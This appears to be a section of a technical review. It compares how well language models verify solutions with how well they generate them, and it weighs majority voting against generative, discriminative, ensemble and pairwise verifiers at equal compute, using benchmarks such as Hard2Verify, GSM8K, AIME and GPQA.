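In the studies so far, a judge could often find the right answer itself and compare it with a short final answer. This works less well for a proof, which can contain errors even if its conclusion is true. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and marked 1,080 steps (58 percent) as correct.

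Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that, for nearly all solutions, the share of steps the model judged correctly was higher than the share that were correct. They take this to suggest that verifying tends to be easier than generating, and that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

The comparison gives the judge a head start, because a judge that accepts every step already scores the share that the generator got right. To score higher, it only has to catch more incorrect steps than it wrongly rejects correct ones:

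judged correctly − generated correctly = errors caught − correct steps rejected

Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that wrote none of the solutions, caught only 10 percent of the incorrect steps in the whole collection and accepted 98 percent of the correct ones. It therefore judged 61 percent of all steps correctly, more than the 58 percent that were correct, although its chance-corrected score was only 9. The three generators judged much better, with chance-corrected scores of 73 for GPT-5, 67 for Gemini and 41 for Claude on all the solutions together. But judging a higher share of steps correctly than were generated correctly does not by itself show that verification is easier than generation.

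The marking rules also increase the difference. The experts marked any step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect, even if the step itself was valid, and the judges were told to do the same. If a ten-step solution has a mistake in the fourth step and all the later steps depend on it, the generator gets 3 out of 10, while a judge that notices the mistake and follows the rule gets 10 out of 10.

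Whole solutions avoid the problem with dependent steps. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as correct only if every step is, and their published rates imply that this was true of 42 of the 200. Claude wrote 4 of these in 72 attempts (6 percent), and the other two models wrote 38 in 128 attempts (30 percent). The next table shows how well judges separated correct solutions from incorrect ones:

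| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 93.7% | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 58.9% | 56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 16.5% | 14 |

The three generators' scores, which are already corrected for guessing, are far above their solving rates. This gap supports Pandit and colleagues' conclusion better than their own comparison does.

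However, the scores include solutions by all three generators, and Claude's were almost always wrong. A judge that rejected Claude's solutions and accepted all the others, without reading any mathematics, would score 34. The three judges score much higher, but they might still benefit from recognizing a weak generator or a hard problem. Gemini was also worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the others', so its score on its own work alone could be lower. And a judge can reject a flawed solution after finding one error, while a generator has to avoid them all. This last difference is a reason judging proofs would be easier even at equal compute.

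Pandit and colleagues used similar kinds of compute for generating and judging. They ran GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and Claude with thinking enabled as generators, and all reasoning models at the maximum setting as judges. Judges could write up to 32,000 tokens. How much the models wrote in each role remains unclear, and length matters in this task. When gpt-oss-20B went from low to high reasoning effort as a judge, the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps rose from 60 to 71 percent. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort verdicts did not meaningfully improve performance. Matching the number of verdicts would therefore not make up for a difference in their length.

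### Solutions with a deleted step

The weaker judges in *Hard2Verify* often accepted claims without enough justification. In one case, Claude's proof had left out part of a case analysis, and an open-weight judge accepted the step. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this weakness by deleting a required step from worked solutions to GSM8K problems, or by adding an invented fact, and asking a judge whether the answer followed. The next table shows how often four judges called a solution invalid, with about 150 solutions of each kind:

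| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78 and 99 percent of the solutions with a deleted step, and the largest judge passed more of them than the smallest. Madiraju cautions that this doesn't show that the judges accept invalid reasoning. They were prompted to decide whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present, so a judge that could fill in the missing step could reasonably pass the solution.

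The result also fits the idea that judges solve the problem again. A judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the solution's will pass the solution if the final answer is still right after the deletion. But so will a judge that accepts nearly everything. Qwen2.5-3B replied only "VALID" on 148 of 150 items, so at least that judge wrote no reasoning for those items. Madiraju suggests adding solutions with arithmetic errors, which a judge that solves the problem again should reject and a judge that accepts everything would not.

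Gemma-4-26B rejected many more solutions with invented facts than intact ones, so it does not accept everything. Madiraju's explanation is that an extra claim is visible in the text, while a judge notices a missing step only if it reconstructs the derivation. The experiment is small, with no model larger than 26 billion parameters, and it has no solving rate for comparison. It still shows that a judge's score depends on the kind of error in the solutions, since the same judge caught 29 percent of one kind and 5 percent of another.

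### Why the studies disagree

Song and colleagues find that most models have a positive gap on grade-school mathematics, while the scores in *S2J* give most models a gap well below zero on competition mathematics. The same model can show both results. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 66 percent of problems and has a chance-corrected score of 34 when it judges its own solutions, the same as its score on pairs. If it accepts 80 percent of the correct solutions and 46 percent of the incorrect ones, 77 percent of the accepted solutions to a typical problem are correct. The gap is then +11 by the definition in *Mind the Gap* (77 − 66) and −32 as a difference between the two scores (34 − 66). The +11 is useful to a developer who wants to filter a model's output, while the −32 is closer to a measure of whether judging is easier than solving.

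The large gap for whole proofs remains after correcting for guessing, so the correction does not explain the difference between *S2J* and *Hard2Verify*. One likely cause is the type of task. On a problem with a short answer, a judge that can't find the answer has little other evidence to use, especially if the response explains its steps badly. A long proof gives the judge many steps to check, and finding one error is enough to reject it. The low solving rates also matter, because a judge can score much higher than a generator that writes few flawless proofs, but only slightly higher than one that solves 91 percent of MATH problems.

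GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also much stronger than the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models in *S2J*. On the same proofs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a chance-corrected score of only 11. Pandit and colleagues note that their judges rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that some solving ability may be a prerequisite for judging. This agrees with the results of Sun and colleagues and with the failure of the smaller models to check a Sudoku grid. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) allows a wider comparison because it tests 21 post-trained models that each solve problems and reason about solutions.

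The studies also differ in how they choose the solutions to be judged. Song and colleagues use the model's own responses, so the misunderstanding that caused an error may also affect its judgment. Sun and colleagues pair a right response with a wrong one, which reveals that exactly one is right. Pandit and colleagues combine a strong generator's subtle errors with a weaker one's more obvious errors, and Madiraju inserts a particular fault into solutions by hand or with a program. Any of these choices can change a judge's score by tens of points with no change in compute.

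Unequal length may contribute in either direction:

| Study | Solver | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, GSM8K | Up to 512 tokens | Up to 512 tokens, but a justification of at most 50 words, or a single token |
| Song and colleagues, Sudoku | Up to 512 tokens, short worked example | Up to 512 tokens, example with 19 checks |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning allowed | Reasoning allowed, but one prompt asks for a short explanation |
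| Pandit and colleagues | Reasoning enabled | Maximum reasoning, up to 32,000 tokens |

The short justifications on GSM8K and the short explanations in *S2J* could make judging look harder than it is, while the long checks on Sudoku could make it look easier. None of these experiments matched the number of tokens the model actually wrote when solving and when judging, so the size of either effect is unknown.

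## Fixed budgets: voting over answers against step-by-step verification

A fixed total budget solves the problem of unequal lengths if every token counts toward it, because a longer verdict then leaves less compute for everything else. The usual baseline is self-consistency, which uses the whole budget to generate solutions. Verification has beaten it mainly at budgets so large that more votes no longer help.

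### Early comparisons with voting

The early comparisons concerned methods in which models criticize answers and then revise them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated a published experiment in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to grade-school problems. The original experiment had compared debate with a vote over three answers, one per copy. By that standard debate looks slightly better, but each round of debate adds three more responses. On the full GSM8K test set, a vote over the same number of responses did better:

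| Responses per problem | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Even this match favors debate, because it leaves out the tokens the copies use to read one another's answers.

Huang and colleagues also tested self-correction, in which one model reviews its own answer and then answers again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round (three calls) and 89.0 after two. They compared self-correction only with a single answer, but a method that does worse than one answer is unlikely to beat a vote over three. Earlier studies that reported gains had used an answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. On a writing task, an apparent gain came from the prompts. The model had to use 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use all of them. Once the first prompt said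 this too, a single attempt covered 81.8 percent of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1 percent. A comparison at equal compute is therefore still unfair if one role gets better instructions.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues compared seven strategies, including voting, debate and self-correction, mostly with up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually did best. The main exception was Tree-of-Thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions, evaluates them and continues only the promising ones. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, voting with GPT-4 soon stopped improving, and Tree-of-Thoughts beat it by a wide margin even after they counted its larger budget. With GPT-3.5, voting did better. When they replaced GPT-4's evaluations with random ones, accuracy fell steeply, so much of the accuracy of Tree-of-Thoughts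 depended on those evaluations.

The judges in that study were often poor. GPT-4, giving one-word verdicts, accepted 99.2 percent of correct GSM8K answers but rejected only 15.6 percent of incorrect ones, for a chance-corrected score of 15. Its score on competition problems was 37. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) later tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. It found that the debate methods often failed to beat a single chain of thought or a vote over answers, even when they used much more compute.

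### Generative verification at equal compute

Singhi and colleagues made the same comparison for generative verifiers. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to 128 problems drawn at random from the test set of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. A copy of the model, trained on verdicts by GPT-4o, then judged the solutions. The researchers sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 verdicts per solution, and tested all 54 combinations of powers of two within those limits. They took the solution with the highest average verdict as the answer. For voting, they used 1 to 256 solutions and no verdicts.

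A single draw of, say, eight solutions could be lucky or unlucky, so they calculated the average over all possible draws from the larger pool. With *N* solutions ranked by the verifier, the expected accuracy of choosing the best of *k* is:

accuracy = Σ (*N* − *i* − 1 choose *k* − 1) × α_i / (*N* choose *k*)

Here α_i is 1 if the solution with *i* others ranked above it is correct, and 0 otherwise. The first factor counts the groups of *k* in which that solution ranks highest. Because the formula averages over all groups of *k*, a method can gain a fraction of a solved problem.

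With 32 verdicts per solution, verification needed a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy. But Singhi and colleagues counted each verdict as using as much compute as two solutions, so a solution with its 32 verdicts used as much as 65 solutions without verdicts, and verification used about 16 times as much compute as voting. At equal compute, voting was more accurate at small budgets, and verification needed 8 times as much compute to match it. This multiple is probably lower than 16 because the comparison also included combinations with fewer than 32 verdicts.

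At larger budgets verification overtook voting. Its best result was 3.8 percent above voting's best and took 128 times as much compute. That multiple partly reflects where voting stopped improving. Voting leveled off at around 128 solutions, and 128 times that is 16,384, almost exactly the compute for the largest combination in the experiment (256 solutions with 32 verdicts each, or 16,640). A vote over 16,640 solutions would presumably have been no more accurate than a vote over 128, so the extra compute produced an improvement that voting could not have matched at any budget. A still larger verification budget might have added more. The budget was already very large in absolute terms, up to 17 million output tokens per problem if every solution and verdict reached its length limit.

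The same pattern appeared with other models and problems:

| Model and problems | Compute to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no verifier training, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
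| Llama-3.3-70B, no verifier training, GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, no verifier training, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME is an invitational competition for strong high-school students. Its problems are harder than the MATH problems on which the verifier trained, so the near doubling there shows that the verifier remained useful on harder problems. Verification also helped most on the hardest problems within MATH, where its accuracy was up to 30 percent higher than voting's in relative terms (an increase from 20 to 26 percent, for example, would be 30 percent).

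The individual gains are small. If they are percentage points, 3.8 percent of 128 problems is about five problems, and 2.5 percent of the 64 GPQA questions is fewer than two. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so QwQ-32B's gain is less than one problem. If the gains are relative, they are smaller still. In all six tests, voting led at small budgets and verification led at large ones, and this agreement is better evidence than any single gain.

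The exact multiples also depend on the assumed length of a verdict. If the trained verifier's verdicts had been 0.4 times as long as a solution, a ratio that GPT-4o's average token counts suggest, the eightfold multiple would fall to about two, before counting the text the verifier reads. But voting could also have used its compute more efficiently. Singhi and colleagues drew the same number of solutions for every problem in a given vote, even when the first few agreed. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) describes a method that stops sampling once the answers converge, which needs up to 7.9 times fewer samples and loses less than 0.1 percent in accuracy. A verifier could similarly save compute by giving fewer verdicts on solutions that are clearly right or wrong.

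The last three rows of the table are the most relevant to whether a model judges better than it solves, because the same model filled both roles without special training. That model, QwQ-32B, is a reasoning model, and it had a limit of 32,768 tokens in each role, including its thinking. As a solver, it received only the problem and a request to mark its answer. As a judge, it was also given a list of things to check, including each step, every calculation and the logical flow, and it had to explain any error it found. Some of the small gain from judging could therefore come from the more detailed prompt.

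### How to divide a budget between solutions and verdicts

An experimenter who uses a verifier still has to choose between more solutions and more verdicts on each. With too few solutions, none may be correct, and with too few verdicts, the verifier may not recognize a correct one. To find the best division, Singhi and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 verdicts per solution with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each number of solutions, they plotted accuracy against total compute as the number of verdicts increased, then smoothed the curves. At each budget they noted which curve was highest, which gave the best number of solutions, *S*. They found the best number of verdicts, *V*, in the same way, with the roles of the two quantities reversed. Finally, they fitted a power of the total compute *C* to each:

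*S* ∝ *C*^0.57

*V* ∝ *C*^0.39

With ten times the budget, the best number of solutions rises by a factor of about 3.7 and the best number of verdicts per solution by about 2.5. The exponents for solutions and verdicts were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Singhi and colleagues conclude that solutions should increase 1.5 to 2 times faster than verdicts, referring to the ratio of the exponents, though for Qwen that ratio is about 2.3.

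These exponents are rough, and their second decimal place means little. When verdicts use most of the compute, *C* is nearly proportional to *S* × *V*, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. The sums for the three models are 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12, and separate fits to a coarse grid can easily produce errors of this size.

The best policy still uses most of its compute for verification, and a growing share as the budget increases, even though the number of solutions grows faster than the number of verdicts per solution. This is because every new solution needs its own verdicts. With four verdicts per solution, each as long as two solutions, generation takes 11 percent of the compute. If the budget grows tenfold and the number of verdicts per solution rises to about ten, generation's share falls to about 5 percent. The exponents apply only to methods that use a verifier, since the fit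 left out voting, which was more accurate at small budgets.

### What voting's lead at small budgets means

Voting also selects among solutions. It treats agreement between independent attempts as evidence that an answer is right, and counting the answers takes almost no compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes self-consistency as "a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution". Singhi and colleagues therefore compared two ways of selecting an answer, so voting's lead at small budgets doesn't show that judging a solution is harder than writing one.

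Even a perfect judge can lose to a vote. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40 percent of independent attempts, and a verdict uses as much compute as two solutions. A budget of six solutions can provide six votes, or two solutions with one verdict each. A perfect judge then succeeds only if at least one of the two solutions is correct, which happens 64 percent of the time. The vote's accuracy again depends on whether the wrong answers agree:

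| Budget in solutions | Perfect judge | Vote, wrong answers all different | Vote, wrong answers all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 80% | 32% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 6% |

With a budget of six, judging leaves too little compute for generating solutions. A budget of 60 gives the judge 20 solutions to choose from, at least one of which is almost certainly correct. Voting does just as well at that budget when the wrong answers differ from one another, but when they are the same, the extra votes make voting less accurate.

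Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare. Two solutions may end in √8 and 2√2, and a simple count would treat these as different. Gupta and colleagues ran their comparison with voting only on multiple-choice questions, because votes on their mathematics problems would first have required grouping equivalent expressions. *$V_1$* (2026) likewise limits majority voting to tasks with objective answers, such as mathematics. Two proofs or two programs will rarely be identical, so a simple vote cannot choose between them. All the tests by Singhi and colleagues had short final answers, where voting works best. We can't tell from their results how well verification would compare with the best use of extra attempts on proofs, the task on which judges did best relative to solvers in *Hard2Verify*.

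A vote also ignores the reasoning behind an answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel counts as much as a valid one. A judge may correctly reject that solution, but in a comparison based on final answers, the rejection can only lower the judge's score.

### Why voting levels off

As the number of samples grows, a vote converges on the model's most common answer to the problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this to show that the accuracy of voting on a whole benchmark approaches a ceiling, which is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. The correct answer can win without a majority. If 30 percent of the samples are right and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 10 percent, the vote will be right with enough samples.

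For example, suppose the right answer appears in 60 percent of samples on seven tenths of the problems and in 40 percent on the rest, and each problem has only one wrong answer. The average accuracy is then:

| Samples per problem | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 101 | 69% |
| No limit | 70% |

After about 100 samples, adding more raises accuracy by less than a point in total. Overall accuracy rises smoothly, but on the harder problems the vote's accuracy falls from 40 percent with one sample to 15 percent with 25 and 2 percent with 101. When Wang and colleagues selected questions on which the correct answer was not the most common one, accuracy also fell in practice as they added samples.

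Verification can raise the ceiling because it uses information other than frequency. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of incorrect ones. On the harder problems, the accepted solutions would include 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent of all samples that are right and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent that are wrong. The right answer is now the most common one among the accepted solutions, at 73 percent. In general, a judge reverses the order of two answers if:

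share of right answers × TPR > share of wrong answers × FPR

Even a much weaker judge would succeed here, since its true positive rate has to be only 1.5 times its false positive rate. But this condition uses the false positive rate for the particular wrong answer that the model prefers. If the model prefers that answer because of a misconception, and applies the same misconception when it judges, it may accept nearly all of these solutions, and verification would then fail on the same problems as voting.

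### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

The decline on harder problems is common on difficult science questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models each answer all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, 64 times and compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote over all 64 for each question.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
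| Accuracy of one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which the vote was less accurate | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy with the best number of votes for each question | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Bahuguna formed his hypotheses on 47 of the questions and confirmed them on the other 151. On those 151, voting over Qwen's answers was no more accurate than taking a single answer (31.8 percent for both), so the average gain from voting came from the first 47 questions, which were easier.

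Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because it can gain more on a question than it can lose. If the most common answer is wrong, voting loses at most the accuracy of a single answer, which is usually below 50 percent. If the most common answer is right, voting can gain up to about 75 points, because with four options the right answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

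The last row of the table uses the answer key to choose between 1 and 64 votes for each question. It overstates what this choice could achieve, because the same samples determine the best number and measure its accuracy. Bahuguna estimates that the real room for improvement over a single answer is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. He then tried choosing without the key. In one method, the model gave eight answers and stopped if at least 75 percent of them agreed. Otherwise it took a vote over 64. For Qwen, this used 63 percent as many samples as always voting over 64 and reached almost the same accuracy (36.8 percent), so it saved compute but recovered none of the lost accuracy.

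Agreement was a poor sign of correctness on these questions. Where at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6 percent, slightly lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least. The probability a model gave to its chosen option also did not help to choose between its answers to the same question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven methods that give more weight to confident answers, across eight models and five benchmarks. None clearly improved on a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations.

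Bahuguna's results may not apply to stronger models. Llama was barely better than guessing, neither model was a reasoning model, and GPQA's wrong options were designed to be plausible, which encourages samples to agree on the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares models with and without written reasoning, and its results suggest two opposite effects. Reasoning made the remaining errors more alike, which hurts voting, but it also reduced the number of affected problems by a factor of 2.7.

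In a second set of 64 samples from Qwen, at least one answer was right on 188 or more of the 198 questions, so a perfect judge could have scored about 95 percent. That figure may overstate how much a judge can add. With four options, 64 attempts will often include the right letter by luck, and to pick it out every time, a judge would have to know the science that the solver lacks.

The GPQA result from Singhi and colleagues suggests that a model gains little from judging its own solutions. Verification with Llama-3.3-70B used 256 times the compute of voting and gained only 2.5 percent over it. One possible reason is that the model makes the same mistakes in both roles, as the larger DeepSeek model in *S2J* seemed to do on GPQA.

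## Fixed budgets with cheaper or different verifiers

In the tests by Singhi and colleagues, a written verdict used as much compute as two solutions, and the judge was usually the solver or a trained copy of it. Both choices put verification at a disadvantage. A check that takes almost no compute would leave nearly the whole budget for solutions, and a different model may notice mistakes that the solver would repeat when judging.

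### Scores combined with votes

Montgomery and colleagues used a discriminative verifier, which outputs a single score instead of a written verdict. They built it from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters by replacing its word-predicting layer with a scoring layer, and trained it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The verifier reads only the final write-up of a solution, because including the long chain of thought before it made the verifier less accurate. Scoring added only 2 percent to the number of operations because the solver was much larger, with 32 billion parameters.

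Simply taking the solution with the highest score worked worse than voting on both AIME exams. As the number of solutions grows, so does the chance that a wrong one gets an unusually high score. Montgomery and colleagues therefore tested two ways of combining scores with votes. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. The other method averages those scores and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

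value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln *N* / (*n* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of solutions and *n* the number that reach this answer. Suppose that 32 solutions end in three different answers (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, common | 17 | 0.30 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| Right | 14 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 0.38 |
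| Wrong, rare | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

A plain vote picks the common wrong answer. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gives the rare wrong answer, unless a correct solution scores above 0.95. Both combined methods pick the right answer.

In the real tests, each method chose among 32 solutions:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
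| Plain vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average minus penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

The combined methods beat the plain vote by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Verification adds two percent to the compute for 32 solutions, which is less than the compute for one more solution, so the comparison is very nearly at equal compute. Written verdicts usually do worse than the plain vote at this budget. The gain is small, though, less than one problem on a 30-problem AIME exam. The published intervals of about half a point account only for variation in which 32 solutions were drawn from a larger pool, not for variation in the exam problems.

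Montgomery and colleagues then compared these methods with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes long reasoning, and combined its verdicts with votes in the same way. Heimdall did best with two verdicts per solution. The average costs they report show roughly how many solutions each method could afford on AIME 2025:

| Operations per problem | Solutions with scores | Solutions with two written verdicts each | Lead of the scores |
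|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 2 | 6.1 points |
| 1 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 4 | 2.5 points |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 34 | 9 | None |

Above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, written verdicts give better results than quick scores. At that budget, nine solutions with written verdicts do as well as 34 with quick scores, so a written verdict is clearly the better check for each solution. But using compute on written verdicts instead of more solutions helps only once additional solutions stop adding much.

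The discriminative verifier's largest reported lead over Heimdall, 15.3 points, comes from a limit of 13.8 minutes per problem. According to the paper's own timings, Heimdall could check only one solution in that time, or barely two, so it had almost no choice, while the discriminative verifier could choose from about 16. With 15.7 minutes, Heimdall could check four, and the lead fell to 2.8 points. At 22.5 minutes, the lead disappeared.

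These budgets cover inference only. To train the discriminative verifier, Montgomery and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 32,000 problems, partly from a published collection, and graded them against an answer key. Those 320,000 responses would be enough for 10,000 votes over 32 solutions each, and some came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than the solver. Heimdall's training isn't counted either. The result is useful to someone with many problems to solve, but it doesn't show whether an untrained model judges better than it solves, because the verifier is a small model trained on graded solutions.

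### Weighting many weak verifiers

Another approach uses far more compute on verification at first and then tries to compress the result. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 open-source reward models and judges to score 100 Llama-3.3-70B responses to each question. Their system, Weaver, combines these scores to select a response. They define the generation-verification gap as the share of questions with at least one correct response minus the share for which Weaver selects a correct one. This gap can't be negative. It measures how far selection falls short of a perfect judge, so it doesn't show whether a model is better at judging answers than at solving problems.

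A simple average of the scores works badly because the verifiers differ so much. Used alone, the best can select a correct response 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst. Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability almost entirely from how often the verifiers agree, rather than by checking them against an answer key. It converts each score into an accept or reject verdict and discards the least reliable verifiers. It then assumes that verifiers err independently, meaning that once we know whether a response is correct, one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

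Let *p* be the share of responses that are correct, and *k* each verifier's chance-corrected score (TPR − FPR). The assumption implies, for verifiers 1 and 2:

P(both accept) − P(1 accepts) × P(2 accepts) = *p*(1 − *p*) × *k*₁ × *k*₂

Two good verifiers therefore accept the same responses more often than chance would predict. With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknown scores. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and the joint acceptances exceed chance by 6 points for verifiers 1 and 2, 3 points for 1 and 3, and 2 points for 2 and 3. Then:

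*k*₁² = (0.06 × 0.03) / (0.02 × 0.25) = 0.36

If the verifiers are better than guessing, *k*₁ is 0.6, and the other two scores are 0.4 and 0.2. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs at once and estimates *p* from a labeled sample of about 1 percent of the questions. Acceptance by a reliable verifier then raises the estimated probability that a response is correct more than acceptance by a poor one does.

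The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. If several verifiers share a bias, they will agree on the same wrong responses, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

Even so, the improvement over voting was large:

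| | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Vote over 100 responses | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| At least one correct response in 100 | 91.9% | 81.0% |

The average gap, as they define it, fell from 19.7 points with voting to 4.2 with Weaver. A simple average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1 percent, less than voting. The GPQA result contrasts with the 2.5 percent that Singhi and colleagues gained when the same Llama model judged its own solutions to GPQA questions. The question sets differ, and many of Weaver's verifiers had special training, but the contrast fits the idea that a model judging itself repeats its mistakes.

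The table compares methods at 100 responses, not at equal compute. Running all the verifiers took 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), while generating the responses seems to have taken about one. The same compute could have generated about 3,500 responses for a vote. A larger vote probably wouldn't have helped much. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared methods by total compute, voting leveled off early, while Weaver kept improving up to budgets at least 64 times as large.

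They then trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict the ensemble's output from the question and a response. It kept 98.2 percent of Weaver's performance and added 0.57 percent to the compute for generation. They report a 99.97 percent saving in verification compute. Total compute, including generation, fell from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs, or by about 97 percent. These ratios are more believable than the absolute figures, because by the standard formula 1.01 exaFLOPs would mean about 72,000 tokens per response, far more than Llama-3.3-70B normally writes.

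On GPQA Diamond, the small model beat voting by 23.2 points with almost the same inference compute. This margin is about ten times the gain from Montgomery and colleagues' scores. But the small model trained on 80 percent of the benchmark's questions, which left about 40 for the test, so its accuracy is uncertain by roughly 14 points in either direction.

Training also takes considerable compute. If the full ensemble judged 100 responses to each of the roughly 158 training questions, it used as much compute as generating 100 responses to about 5,400 more questions. A user with a new kind of question might have to spend this compute again. The compute that other developers used to train the 33 verifiers isn't counted.

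### Comparing two solutions instead of scoring one

Scores from a language model often bunch together at the top of the scale. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs, four of them correct. When the same model rated each program separately from 1 to 10, it gave 12 of them a 10, and the program selected was too slow for large inputs. When it compared the programs in pairs, it preferred a faster, correct one. On another problem, the model separately rated the only correct program of 16 an 8 and an incorrect one a 10, but the correct program won its direct comparisons.

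In their method, each judging call shows the model two solutions and asks for a rating of both. The higher rating wins, and the margin determines how much the win counts:

weight = |rating 1 − rating 2| / 9

A win by 9 to 3 has a weight of 0.67, and a win by 6 to 5 has a weight of 0.11. Ties get a small minimum weight. A solution's final value is its weighted share of wins.

Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, which is too many to compare, so Singh and colleagues use 16, 32 or 48 comparisons. The procedure first compares every solution with a few others. It then pairs solutions with similar values, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because those comparisons are the most informative about the ranking. With 48 comparisons, gpt-oss-20b reached 76.3 percent on 131 programming problems, compared with 72.5 percent when the pairs were random, a difference of about five problems.

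With 16 solutions per problem, comparing pairs of solutions beat rating each one separately by 4.3 to 10 points in the highlighted results. Comparing pairs can use more judging calls, however, so another test fixed the total number of calls, counting each solution and each judgment as one. A budget of 64 calls is enough for 16 solutions and 48 comparisons, or for 32 solutions with one rating each. With that budget, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45 percent on programming problems with pairs and 33 percent with separate ratings.

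The two arrangements make the same number of calls, but comparing pairs uses more tokens because each comparison reads two solutions. The pairwise arrangement reads 96 solutions in total, and the one with separate ratings reads 32. If a judgment is as long as a solution, their input and output total 160 and 96 solution lengths respectively, so comparing pairs takes about 1.7 times as many tokens. The ratio hardly changes if judgments are shorter. Part of the 12-point lead could therefore come from extra compute, although more ratings might not help a judge that gives nearly every program a 10.

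The main comparisons also leave out voting. This makes sense for programs, but Singh and colleagues also tested competition mathematics, where voting was possible. The results show that a judge works better when it compares solutions in pairs than when it rates them separately, but they don't show that pairwise judging beats voting on the same budget.

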